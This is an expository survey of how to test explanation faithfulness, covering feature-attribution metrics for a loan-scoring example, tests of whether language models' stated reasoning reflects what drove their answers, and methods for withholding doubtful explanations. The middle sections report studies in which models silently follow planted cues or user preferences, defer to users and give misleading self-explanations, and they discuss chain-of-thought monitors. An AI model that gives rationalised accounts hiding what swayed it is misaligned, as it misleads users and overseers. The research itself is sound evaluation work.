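They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send to refused applicants, listing the principal reasons for refusal. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would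 have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

A deletion test gives yet another result. Removing the two reasons listed in the Shapley notice lowers the score by 5.5, while removing late payments and credit use lowers it by 7. The Shapley notice's reasons have the smaller effect even though its arithmetic is correct. A lender that mainly wants to help applicants find errors has reason to prefer the notice with the larger deletion effect. But deletion isn't always the better guide, because removing a reason doesn't change the score when another reason can take its place.

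Faithfulness metrics also disagree in experiments on real models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular metrics correlate weakly and that the method ranked highest by one is often ranked lowest by another. It recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they conflict. That is sound advice for a published comparison, but a live system has to act on each case. Before seeing the results, its developer should decide what the explanation is meant to tell the user and give most weight to the test that fits that purpose, because choosing the test afterwards can make almost any explainer look good.

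### Repeating the explanation

Explanations can also fail by changing when they shouldn't. A *stability* test makes small changes to the input, explains each altered copy, and compares the results. A common formula takes the worst case among the copies:

instability = largest value of (change in the explanation ÷ change in the input)

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) used 20 altered copies of each input and reported both the average and the largest change in the explanation. The largest change matters because the average can look acceptable even when one copy produces a completely different explanation.

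Testing stability takes many model runs because every copy needs a new explanation. If an explainer samples the model 100 times, ten copies need 1,000 runs. *VARSHAP* (2025), which introduces a variant of SHAP, used ten samples for its stability tests. The result also depends on units, because a change of one year and a change of £1,000 count equally unless the developer puts the features on a common scale.

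It is tempting to read instability as proof of a faulty explainer. The lender from the first section shows why this can be wrong. Suppose the ten bonus points for low debt and a long-held job require at least five years in the job. Two applicants have the same low debt, but one has been in her job for 4.9 years and the other for 5.0. The second gets ten extra points, which SHAP divides equally between debt and years. The score for debt rises by 5 and the score for years by 5.2, because the extra tenth of a year is worth 0.2 points anyway. The instability is

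√(5² + 5.2²) ÷ 0.1 = 72

compared with 2 for the same change in the model without a bonus. The explainer has done nothing wrong. A smoother explanation would score better on stability and would hide the cliff edge between the two applicants, which is just what a loan officer should know about.

The developer can find out why an explanation changes by varying one thing at a time. She can first rerun the explainer on the same input. If the model's score stays the same but the explanation differs, the explainer's random sampling is responsible. She can then fix the random seed, change the input slightly, and compare the score and the explanation with the earlier ones. If both jump, the explanation may reflect a real change in the model's behavior. If only the explanation jumps, it is more suspect, but this isn't conclusive, because a model can compute the same score in different ways on either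 side of a boundary. A deletion test on both inputs would show whether each explanation fits its input.

Stability doesn't show that an explanation is right. A program that gave every applicant the same three reasons would have an instability of zero. Bove and colleagues also note that explanations tend to be less stable the more closely they describe one particular case. A developer who selects explainers for stability alone may end up with vague explanations.

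### Intervals on the scores

Running the explainer repeatedly shows how much of an attribution is sampling noise, but it is slow. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, versions of LIME and SHAP that estimate this noise from a single run. LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, both fit a weighted linear model to altered copies of the input. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP fit the same model but treat its coefficients as uncertain. They give each feature a score and a 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the method's assumptions hold.

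Suppose the applicant's job history has a score of −2 with an interval from −6 to +2. It's unclear whether her job history helped or hurt, so the system shouldn't list it as a reason for refusal. If the intervals of two features overlap heavily, there is also little basis for ranking one above the other. In one of Slack and colleagues' examples, which used data on whether defendants were rearrested, it was unclear after 100 samples which feature mattered most, but after 2,000 the defendant's sex clearly ranked first.

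After a small initial batch of S samples, a formula estimates how many more the explainer needs:

extra samples = 4s² ÷ (p × (W ÷ 1.96)²) − S

Here s² is the squared error of the linear fit, p is the average closeness of the altered copies to the original, W is the margin the developer will tolerate on each score, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With made-up values of s² = 0.1, p = 0.5 and S = 200, a margin of 0.1 needs about 107 more samples. A margin of 0.05 needs about 1,029 more, because halving the margin quadruples the total. The number of samples needed also varies greatly between inputs, so any fixed number will be too large for some and far too small for others. For images of the handwritten digit 4, it ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest margin that Slack and colleagues tried, and up to 20,000 at tighter ones.

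Because the true importance of each feature was unknown, Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by checking how often they contained the value the same explainer produced with 10,000 samples. On a German dataset of 1,000 loan applications, BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained that value 96.9% of the time and BayesSHAP's 89.6%. The intervals are good at predicting whether more sampling would change an explanation, but they don't show whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

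The difference matters most for strongly non-linear models. If LIME fits a straight line across the lender's five-year threshold, more samples will shrink the interval towards zero, but the line will still misdescribe the step. BayesLIME also estimates how badly the line fits the model, an error that more samples don't remove. A developer needs to look at both figures, because a poor fit is more misleading when the interval is narrow.

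### Comparing explainers

Many practitioners run several explainers and look for agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements. They rarely compared raw scores, since LIME and SHAP scores have different meanings. Instead, they compared the top features, their order and the direction of each one's effect. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

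The simplest measure is *feature agreement*, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = number of shared features among the top k ÷ k

If SHAP's top three features are income, debt and years in job, and LIME's are income, debt and age, agreement is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. This score means less when the model has few features, because two explainers that each picked three at random would average 60% agreement with five features and 15% with twenty. The measure also ignores whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, so the two bankruptcy explanations could score 100%.

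Krishna and colleagues then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. There is no established way to settle such a conflict. Agreement between two explainers often isn't evidence that they are correct, so showing an explanation only when they agree is not a reliable check.

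Agreement between explainers is good evidence only if they would make different mistakes. LIME and KernelSHAP fit the same kind of linear model and differ mainly in how much weight they give each altered copy, so both can be wrong in the same way on a model with sharp thresholds or strong interactions. Known attacks can also deceive both, and Slack and colleagues expect the Bayesian versions to be vulnerable too. In the sanity checks, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which builds on it, both produced heatmaps that hardly changed when the researchers randomised the model. The two would often agree with each other, and with an edge detector, because all three follow the outlines in the picture.

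Disagreement between SHAP and LIME is also weak evidence, because the two can differ even when both are faithful. It is best used to prompt a further check. If the methods list different features, the system can run a deletion test on each list. If they disagree about a feature's direction, the system can change that feature and check which way the score moves. Either check takes little computation compared with running the second explainer, and it tests the attribution against the model itself, which the second explainer does not do.

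### Distance from the training data

The cheapest check needs no extra runs of the model. It measures how far the new case lies from the most similar cases in the training data and turns the distance d into a familiarity score, for instance

familiarity = 1 ÷ (1 + d)

An applicant whose average distance from her nearest neighbours is 0.25 scores 0.8, and one whose average distance is 3 scores 0.25. It seems reasonable to distrust an explanation for someone unlike anyone in the model's training data.

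In practice, the familiarity score is a poor guide to explanation quality. Stradiotti and colleagues measured how often it ranked a good explanation above a bad one, where 50% is chance. With simulated quality ratings, it did so 61% of the time on breast cancer data, 54% on sleep recordings and 63% on a dataset often used for income prediction. When real people rated explanations of soccer shots, the figure was only 39%, so familiar shots tended to have the worse-rated explanations. The score depends only on the case, so it would be the same for any explanation of that case. A model that has learned a shortcut will use it even on the most ordinary applicants, who have the highest familiarity scores.

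The accuracy of a prediction is not a reliable guide to the quality of its explanation. Pereira and colleagues ran LIME, KernelSHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time on 32 datasets, and compared cases that every model got right with cases that every model got wrong. Explanation quality did not consistently follow accuracy and seemed to depend more on the complexity of the dataset and how its features were distributed. A cut-off for explanation quality that works for one lender's data may therefore be too strict or too lenient for another's, even if both use the same model type and explanation method.

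## Checking a language model's account of its own answer

The checks in the last section need a list of features with scores, but a language model explains itself in ordinary prose. Suppose the loan officer uses a language model as an assistant. It recommends refusing an applicant and writes that her debts are high for her income. The deciding factor may actually have been a remark in her file that the branch manager had doubts about her, and the explanation would read the same either way.

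*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out the problem as a pair of functions:

answer = f(prompt, hidden factors)

explanation = g(prompt, answer, hidden factors)

The hidden factors include tendencies the model picked up in training and randomness in how it generates text. Because the explanation depends on the answer, the model can produce a reason that fits the answer even if that reason didn't influence it. In the paper's example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether Jordan wants to help or to take credit. It chooses helping and explains that staying late seems generous. A model that favoured kind-sounding options could give the same explanation.

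*From Plausible to Actionable* adds that asking for an explanation can change the answer. A developer should therefore test the assistant with the same prompt it runs with for users.

### Support and cause

A model's stated reasons can support its answer without having caused it. High debts support a refusal, but they didn't cause this one if the model would also have recommended refusal with low debts. Equally, a faulty calculation can be a faithful account of how the model reached a wrong answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instructs a model that rates other models' reasoning not to confuse faithfulness with the correctness of the steps.

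Someone who only reads the text can judge whether the stated reasoning supports the answer, but not whether it caused the answer. Even judging support is difficult. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three OpenAI models rate other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. Although the raters saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, they rated 30 of 34 incorrect analyses as partly or fully correct. According to one incorrect analysis, a special character would make a program copy more text than it had room for. The copying functions stop at that character, so the overflow couldn't happen, but all three raters accepted the explanation.

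Some tests that researchers call faithfulness tests don't show whether the stated reason caused the answer either. One measure in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses five questions generated from an explanation. The model judges whether the explanation contains enough information to answer them. An invented reason could easily pass. To learn what caused the answer, the tester has to change something and run the model again.

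### Adding a cue

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the best-known test. The tester asks a model a question, then asks it again with an added cue that favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the tester checks whether its account mentions the cue. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) summarises the 2023 result by saying that models interpreted the evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seemed settled in advance. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and also found unfaithful accounts.

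An invented example shows how the counting works. A developer takes 400 applications that the loan assistant recommends approving. She adds a line to each file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal, then runs them again. The assistant now recommends refusing 100 of them.

| Recommendation with the added line | Account says the line influenced it | Account mentions the line only | No mention | Total |
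|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to refusal | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Still approval | 15 | 45 | 240 | 300 |

If any mention counts, half of the 100 accounts pass. But an account that notes the manager's view and then argues from the applicant's debts still hides what happened. On the stricter count only 30% pass, and the rate of silent influence across all cases is

25% switched × 70% without acknowledgement = 17.5%.

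Some of the switches may have nothing to do with the manager. Suppose the developer also reruns the original files with no added line, and 20 of the 400 recommendations change anyway. Then perhaps 20 of the 100 switches were due to chance. If all 20 were among the accounts that didn't acknowledge the line, the pass rate is really 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. Without the extra run, she would count random changes in the recommendations as failed accounts.

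*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) applied the stricter count to 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its 5,000 prompts raised contested questions, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and revealed which side the user preferred. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in material a software tool returned to the model. It was either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw emails, notes and browsing history.

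All 15 models were less likely to acknowledge tailoring their answer when the preference came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They were also less likely to acknowledge it when they had to infer the preference. Difficulty reading the material doesn't seem to explain this, since each of the 11 models Gema and colleagues checked could identify the preference more than 80% of the time. A loan assistant that pulls up case notes and emails works largely with this kind of material.

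The exact rates are less certain than the overall pattern. Each scenario came with a preference for either side, so a model that ignored the preference could still match it by chance if it took a side. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took neither side when no preference was given, but some chance matches probably remain. A second model rated the same accounts and found a higher acknowledgement rate for every model than the first rater had, but it found the same main differences.

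Telling a model to name its sources and say how each one shaped its answer had mixed results. The instruction narrowed the gap in silent influence between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mostly because silent influence from user messages rose, so the models' accounts were no better.

Results also depend on which text the tester reads. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the cue in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the answer text. Keyword matching is crude, and the paper notes that its rates vary with the method of classification. But the gap is nearly 60 points, so a good score on the reasoning gives little assurance to a user who sees only the answer.

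*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that many accounts that leave out the cue are incomplete rather than unfaithful. When the model was allowed to generate more text, mentions of a professor's hint rose sharply, but mentions of hints in metadata or black squares barely rose. A causal analysis also found that the hint influenced the answer through reasoning that never mentioned it. The automated judge used to detect mentions was inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones, but the paper reports that its conclusions held up in further checks.

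This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning decorative, but a weaker reason to show the explanation to a user. The loan officer needs to know that the manager's remark decided the case, and she won't learn that from an explanation that passes on the remark's influence without mentioning it.

### Changing or removing the stated reason

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the tester can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *CASE* (2026) describes two versions. The filler test replaces the whole text with dots and measures

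share of answers that change = changed answers ÷ all answers.

In the early-answering test, a tester cuts off the model's reasoning before the first sentence and after each one, and asks for an answer each time. Suppose the loan assistant writes five sentences. It recommends approval with none or only the first, and refusal with two or more, so the last three sentences didn't change the answer. If it instead recommends refusal before the first sentence, it may not have needed the reasoning at all.

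Neither result settles whether the reasoning is true. As in the deletion test, a backup can hide a real cause, so removing the working changes nothing if the model has also memorised the answer. If the answer does change, the text may have helped the model compute it without describing the computation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares such text to scaffolding.

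*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that removing a comma from a prompt can unexpectedly change a model's output. A changed answer after an edit is therefore weak evidence about the model's explanation unless the tester also makes an irrelevant edit of similar size and the answer stays the same.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows that a removal test can rank models in the wrong order. It compared several metrics on two models, one of which was more faithful according to labels of what the models put into words. Removing the reasoning changed that model's output less than the other's, so a removal metric scored it as clearly less faithful. Two other kinds of metric ranked the models correctly, which is some support for them, although the labels are only a proxy for faithfulness.

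These tests don't work on an explanation that comes after the answer, because later text cannot have caused earlier text. The tester has to change the input instead. If the assistant gives high debts as its reason, she lowers the debts in the file and runs the assistant again to see whether the answer changes. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* takes a different approach and rewrites the explanation to support a different answer. If the answer flips when the tester feeds the new version to the model, that shows the model follows explanations it is given, but not that the original explanation produced the original answer.

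### Predicting answers to altered questions

A faithful explanation should also help a reader work out what the model would do in a slightly different case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns this into a measurement. A second model sees a question, the first model's answer and an altered question, and predicts the answer to the altered one. It does this with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

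gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions built from real records, such as patient or employee data. The two questions in a pair usually differed in at most two facts. Gains averaged over five predictor models ranged from 11% to 37%. They varied even more by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

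Most of this gain seems to come from having a sensible argument for the answer, which any capable model could write, rather than from self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the gain was 88% to 95% as large. Self-explanations were still better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in every family, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

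Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the altered question wrong after reading them. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

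Even the best explanation can get an imperfect score, because some models give different answers to the same question on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, a perfect predictor would have reached a gain of 78%; the measured gain was 36%.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* presents its method as a replacement for cue tests, on the grounds that planted cues change newer models' answers less often, leaving testers fewer changed answers to examine. How often the answers change depends on the model and the cue. Hase and Potts still changed 35% of the answers that gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave to exam questions with cues.

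### Training models to give faithful accounts

Hase and Potts used the prediction test to train models as well as to measure them. They gave a model questions with and without a cue, and had a second model predict from the first model's account what it would have answered without the cue. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its account to state the cue's influence. Training then favoured the accounts that led to correct predictions over those that didn't.

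On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model could identify 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%. It wrongly attributed the answer to the cue in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The trained model could still defer to the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. The trained model writes that the act is inconsiderate, then that it will adjust its response to match her view.

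Hase and Potts combine the two kinds of error in a single score:

score = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

If a reader believes every account in the loan example, the score is √(0.30 × 0.95), or 53%. An assistant that always blamed the manager would score zero.

Training raised this score from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that counted against one. This matters to lenders because the remarks in a loan file are often warnings. On altered questions without planted cues, the second model's accuracy improved by only about two points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better accounts. Training on cues also didn't carry over to those questions. It seems to teach models to disclose certain kinds of influence, which is useful but doesn't ensure that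 their accounts are true in general. A developer who trains a model on one set of cues also needs a different set to test the result.

### Faithfulness and usefulness to an overseer

Li and colleagues argue that whether an account is faithful and whether it helps whoever checks the system need separate evidence. In their code-security study, they suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a vulnerability. One model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This suggests that the stated step had some connection to the answer. But the panel of raters matched the human label on only 42% of that model's analyses, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it on 53%.

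In their other study, by contrast, they added a false claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option. A monitoring model then correctly classified all 22 test cases as swayed or not. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor didn't need the reasoning. The accounts mentioned the expert in 73% of cases, and seven attempts to locate the expert's influence inside the model failed. The monitor's perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the accounts were true.

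Li and colleagues apply this to a university that wants to use the model as a tutor. The evidence would justify using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

Both studies are small, and the difference between the real and random signals was of borderline significance (p = 0.051). The code study is better evidence that the raters were weak than that the account was faithful and they failed to use it. Li and colleagues expect newer models to be better raters, but a better rater's success still wouldn't prove that the account was faithful, because the rater could succeed using only the answer. Similarly, Gema and colleagues found that reading the reasoning improved the ability of a 2026 monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, to spot tailored answers by only one or two points when the preference was in the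 user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool.

### What developers disclose

A lender buying a language model can check what the developer has published about its faithfulness, but that information may be incomplete. Davies and Bearman audited the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 and rated all three as partial on faithfulness. Anthropic now publishes scores for unfaithful reasoning, which persists but is declining in its more powerful models. A year earlier, in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company said it had no workable test dedicated to the problem. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship from September 2026, suggests that the model reasons less faithfully than an earlier one in some scenarios. Google DeepMind doesn't report faithfulness systematically in its safety reports, though its researchers have studied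 it separately.

The companies define and test faithfulness differently, so a buyer can't compare their scores. Davies and Bearman want each developer to publish results from a set of tests, because no single test catches every failure. The set would include cue tests, tests that alter the reasoning, and tests that reword it to see whether the exact wording matters. They also want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw reasoning, since the current figures come mostly from the developers' own evaluations.

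Even full disclosure might not cover the text users read. Li and colleagues note that a summary of the reasoning can leave out hesitation and self-correction or make the argument sound more coherent than it was, and an explanation written for users may depart further from the reasoning to be clearer or more persuasive. The lender has to test the text its officers see on screen.

### Which tests can run on a live answer

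Rates of acknowledgement and prediction gains describe a model or a type of question. A lender can use them to learn that self-explanations are more informative on one kind of case than another, but an officer can't use them to tell whether a particular account is true. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* warns that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. Some of the steps behind these measures can still be run on a single answer.

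| Check | What it needs for one answer | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the text | One run of a rating model | Whether the reasons seem to support the answer |
| Remove a suspected cue | A rerun without that item | Whether the item changed this answer |
| Change a fact the account names | A rerun with the new fact | Whether the answer depends on that fact |
| Cut or replace the reasoning | Access to the raw reasoning and a rerun | Whether the answer needed that text |
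| Alter the question | A prediction from the account and a rerun | Whether the model contradicts its stated rule |

For the loan assistant, the most useful check is probably to remove a suspected cue. The lender can list items that should never decide a case, such as the manager's opinion or the officer's own guess, and rerun the application without each one in turn. If the recommendation changes and the explanation didn't mention the item, the explanation has failed for this applicant. If the recommendation stays the same, the lender has ruled out only that item.

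A single rerun can mislead. Suppose the manager's remark decides 10% of recommendations, and removing it always reverses them. Another 5% of the remaining recommendations change by chance. The check then flags

10% + (5% × 90%) = 14.5%

of all cases, and 31% of those flags are false. If the system requires two reruns to agree, chance changes fall to 0.05² × 90%, or about 0.2% of cases, and only 2% of the flags are false. That assumes chance changes are independent of each other. Borderline applications probably change more often than others, so the real figure would be higher, and the lender can estimate it by rerunning a sample of unaltered files several times.

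## Deciding when to withhold an explanation

The checks in the last two sections score or flag an explanation, and the system then needs a rule for acting on the result. Two published designs provide such a rule for feature attributions. One improves a doubtful explanation with extra computation, and the other withholds both the explanation and its prediction.

The two designs below adapt the *reject option*, an older idea that lets a model decline to predict when it is too uncertain. Other work explains such refusals to users, as *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) does for linear models. In the two designs, doubt about the explanation, rather than the prediction, triggers the refusal.

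### Recomputing doubtful explanations

Computing exact SHAP values for a large model takes too many model runs. A faster option is an *amortized* explainer, a small model that learns from many earlier explanations to predict the scores in a single run. It can be badly wrong on individual cases. In one example from *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024), a language model classified a pizza review as negative, and the amortized explainer missed the phrase "not amazing", which the full SHAP explanation highlighted.

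Monteiro Paes and colleagues first estimate how likely the cheap explanation is to be wrong. They propose two uncertainty scores:

- *Ensemble variance.* The developer trains several copies of the cheap explainer from different random starting points and measures how much their scores vary. Suppose three copies score an applicant's debt at +5, +1 and −3, and her income at −10, −9 and −11. The variance is 10.7 for debt and 0.7 for income, an average of 5.7. The copies agree that her income hurt her but not on whether her debt helped.
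- *Learned error.* The developer trains one more model to predict how far the cheap explanation will be from a sampled one, which runs the original model many times.

The ensemble has a firmer basis, but a developer would have to train and run every copy, and the experiments used 20. Copies trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, so the variance can be low even when the explanation is wrong. The learned score needs only one extra model. On the two text datasets in the experiments, it picked out poor explanations almost as well as a ranking based on the actual errors.

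The developer then chooses the share of cases that will keep the cheap explanation, called the *coverage*. If she chooses 75%, she sorts a set of calibration cases from least to most uncertain and puts the threshold three-quarters of the way up. A computing budget can determine the coverage:

coverage = (n + 1 − B) ÷ n

Here n is the number of model runs a sampled explanation needs, and B is the average number of runs she can make per case. With n = 100 and B = 26, the coverage is 75%. In a batch of 1,000 applications, 750 would take one run each and 250 would take 101 each, for a total of 26,000 runs.

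The cases above the threshold get a blend of the two explanations:

final score = λ × cheap score + (1 − λ) × sampled score

The final score blends the fast explainer's score with the sampled one, and λ is the weight on the fast explainer. If the fast explainer scores debt at −4, sampling gives −10 and λ is 0.25, the final score is −8.5. The developer groups the calibration cases by uncertainty and, for each group, finds the λ that brings the blend closest to a second sampled explanation. Blending helps because a small sample can be less accurate than the fast explainer. This happened on two of the four datasets, where replacing the doubtful explanations with sampled ones increased the error and blending reduced it.

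Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured error as the average squared distance from a very thorough SHAP explanation. They compared the error of all the low-compute explanations with the error of the half that had the lowest uncertainty.

| What the model predicts | Error, all cheap explanations | Error, least uncertain half |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 0.014 | under 0.003 |
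| Whether a news article will be widely shared | 0.032 | under 0.025 |
| Whether a Yelp review is positive | 0.11 | under 0.07 |
| Whether a text is toxic | 0.032 | under 0.007 |

The filter removed most of the error on the income and toxicity data, but only about a fifth on the news data. Developers can't assume that it will work equally well on their own data.

Which explanations should be withheld also depends on how error is measured. Some explanations had a large squared error but still ranked the features in nearly the right order. These would do little harm in a notice that lists only the top reasons, so a lender that sends such notices could train the learned score to predict ranking errors instead.

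In the published conference version, Monteiro Paes and colleagues call an explanation higher-quality if it is close to the compute-intensive one, and they rely on earlier studies for the claim that the compute-intensive one is useful. Their method therefore suits cases where more computing would fix the problem, but it can't correct a fault in SHAP itself. An officer who reads "+5 for low debt", when low debt alone earns nothing, would read the same thing after a perfect recomputation. The method also never withholds an explanation from the user.

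### Learning to reject explanations

Some explanations stay bad however much computing the developer uses. Stradiotti and colleagues designed REX, short for "rejector of low-quality explanations", for these cases. REX is a small classifier trained on example explanations, each with its feature scores, measures of its faithfulness and stability, and a label marking whether it is good. It then gives each new explanation a quality score. If the score is below a threshold, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and leaves the case to a person. They reason that a model shouldn't offer a prediction it can't explain properly, particularly where the law requires a reason.

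People have to supply some of the labels, because no program can calculate whether an explanation satisfies a user. To get more out of each label, REX also lets raters flag individual features whose scores look wrong. It then makes extra training examples by slightly changing the scores that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the flagged ones in an explanation that is good overall. This raised performance by only about 2%, but the flags take little extra effort to collect.

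REX doesn't receive the details of the case it is evaluating. When Stradiotti and colleagues added them, performance usually fell, probably because there were too few labels to learn how explanations relate to cases. Leaving them out could still be a weakness in lending, where a large score for debt might make sense for one applicant and not for another.

Stradiotti and colleagues suggest two ways to set the threshold. The developer can withhold explanations for as many cases as her staff can handle, or she can match the share of explanations that were bad in the training data. The second rule would withhold a large share of explanations if the explainer is poor. In their sleep-recording data, 60% of the explanations counted as low-quality, so the system would withhold more than half of them, but they only tested withholding up to 25%.

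### How well REX finds bad explanations

To test REX on real opinions, Stradiotti and colleagues built a model that estimates the chance that a soccer shot becomes a goal. Its five features included the distance to goal and the goalkeeper's position. They generated SHAP explanations for 1,050 shots and recruited 175 people who watch and play soccer. Each explanation went to five raters, who rated on a five-point scale how well it matched the way they would explain the estimate themselves. Explanations with an average rating below three counted as low-quality.

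The main result is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure used earlier for the familiarity scores. It measures how often the good explanation gets the higher score in a random pair of one good and one bad. Chance is 0.5, and a perfect rejector would get 1.

| Score used to reject | AUROC on the soccer ratings |
|---|---|
| REX | 0.64 |
| A rejector adapted from an existing model of human ratings | 0.53 |
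| Similarity to earlier explanations | 0.49 |
| Confidence of the prediction | 0.46 |
| Similarity of the shot to the training data | 0.39 |

REX was clearly better than the alternatives, but its score of 0.64 is modest. It ranks the bad explanation above the good one in 36 of every 100 such pairs.

The test was also easier than live use would be, because Stradiotti and colleagues dropped explanations on which the raters disagreed strongly, and a working system would have to score those too. After all their filtering, 718 of the 1,050 explanations remained.

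REX did much better on five benchmark datasets, with AUROCs from 0.67 on breast cancer data to 0.99 on data about criminal reoffending. No person rated those explanations. The researchers simulated the labels by calling an explanation good if it passed three tests:

- it was not among the 10% least faithful;
- it was not among the 10% least stable;
- its scores agreed, for most of the features on a prepared list, with what should and shouldn't matter.

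For the two medical datasets, the researchers based the list on clinical guidelines and research. For the reoffending data, the list contained only sex and race, both marked as irrelevant, so an explanation passed the third test only if it gave both features a score of zero. REX receives the feature scores along with the faithfulness and stability measures, so it had little to learn beyond checking two numbers. The AUROC of 0.99 therefore mostly shows that a classifier can learn a simple rule. When the researchers had a language model judge plausibility instead, the AUROC on the same data fell to 0.70, much closer to the result with real raters.

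### Neither design has been tested on decisions

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used no human participants in their experiments. Stradiotti and colleagues asked participants to rate explanations, but never to decide whether to act on a prediction with or without REX. Neither paper shows that withholding or recomputing explanations leads to better decisions.

Users' approval of an explanation is a poor substitute for that evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), several users said explanations made them more willing to act on the AI's advice, but explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted it or how confident they felt. Eye tracking showed that users' attention moved from the shift plan they were deciding on to the explanation, yet a filter trained on what users like would have kept those explanations.

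The closest test of decisions is in *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025). Participants read a question about a photo they couldn't see, along with an AI's answer and explanation, and judged whether the answer was right. Some also saw a quality score for the explanation. This score was the share of the explanation's visual claims that a second model could confirm in the photo, multiplied by a measure of how well the explanation ruled out the other possible answers.

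In one example, the AI says that a photo was taken at noon, citing the shadows and a clock on a building. A second model confirms half of the visual claims, for a score of 0.5. The explanation would also fit "afternoon" fairly well, so it scores only 0.57 on the other measure. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29. This low score was a justified warning, since the correct answer was "afternoon".

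On one of the two datasets, showing this score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut overreliance by 15.4 points, compared with showing the explanation alone. The accuracy figure excludes people who answered "unsure". A random score did not produce this improvement, so it didn't come simply from people being more cautious when they saw a number.

This is encouraging for the idea that explanation quality can guide decisions, but He and colleagues showed every explanation and left learning when to suppress one to future work. Their score checks the explanation against the photo, and they chose it because it tracks whether the answer is right. REX instead checks the explanation against the model and against users' opinions, and neither comparison necessarily reveals much about whether the answer is right.

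### A threshold for the loan officer

Without user trials, a lender can still work out the conditions under which withholding explanations would help. In the loan example, 200 of the 1,000 explanations are bad. If a rejector withholds 250 explanations, 140 of them bad, the officer sees 750 explanations, 60 of them bad. The bad share falls from 20% to 8%, but she no longer sees 110 adequate explanations.

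Whether this is a good trade depends on three quantities. Let c be the cost of withholding an explanation, such as the officer's extra time. Let L be the average loss from showing a bad one. Let e be the fraction of that loss that the fallback prevents, which depends on what she gets instead. If p is the probability that an explanation is bad, the expected costs are:

show it: p × L

withhold it: c + (1 − e) × p × L

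Withholding is cheaper when

p > c ÷ (e × L)

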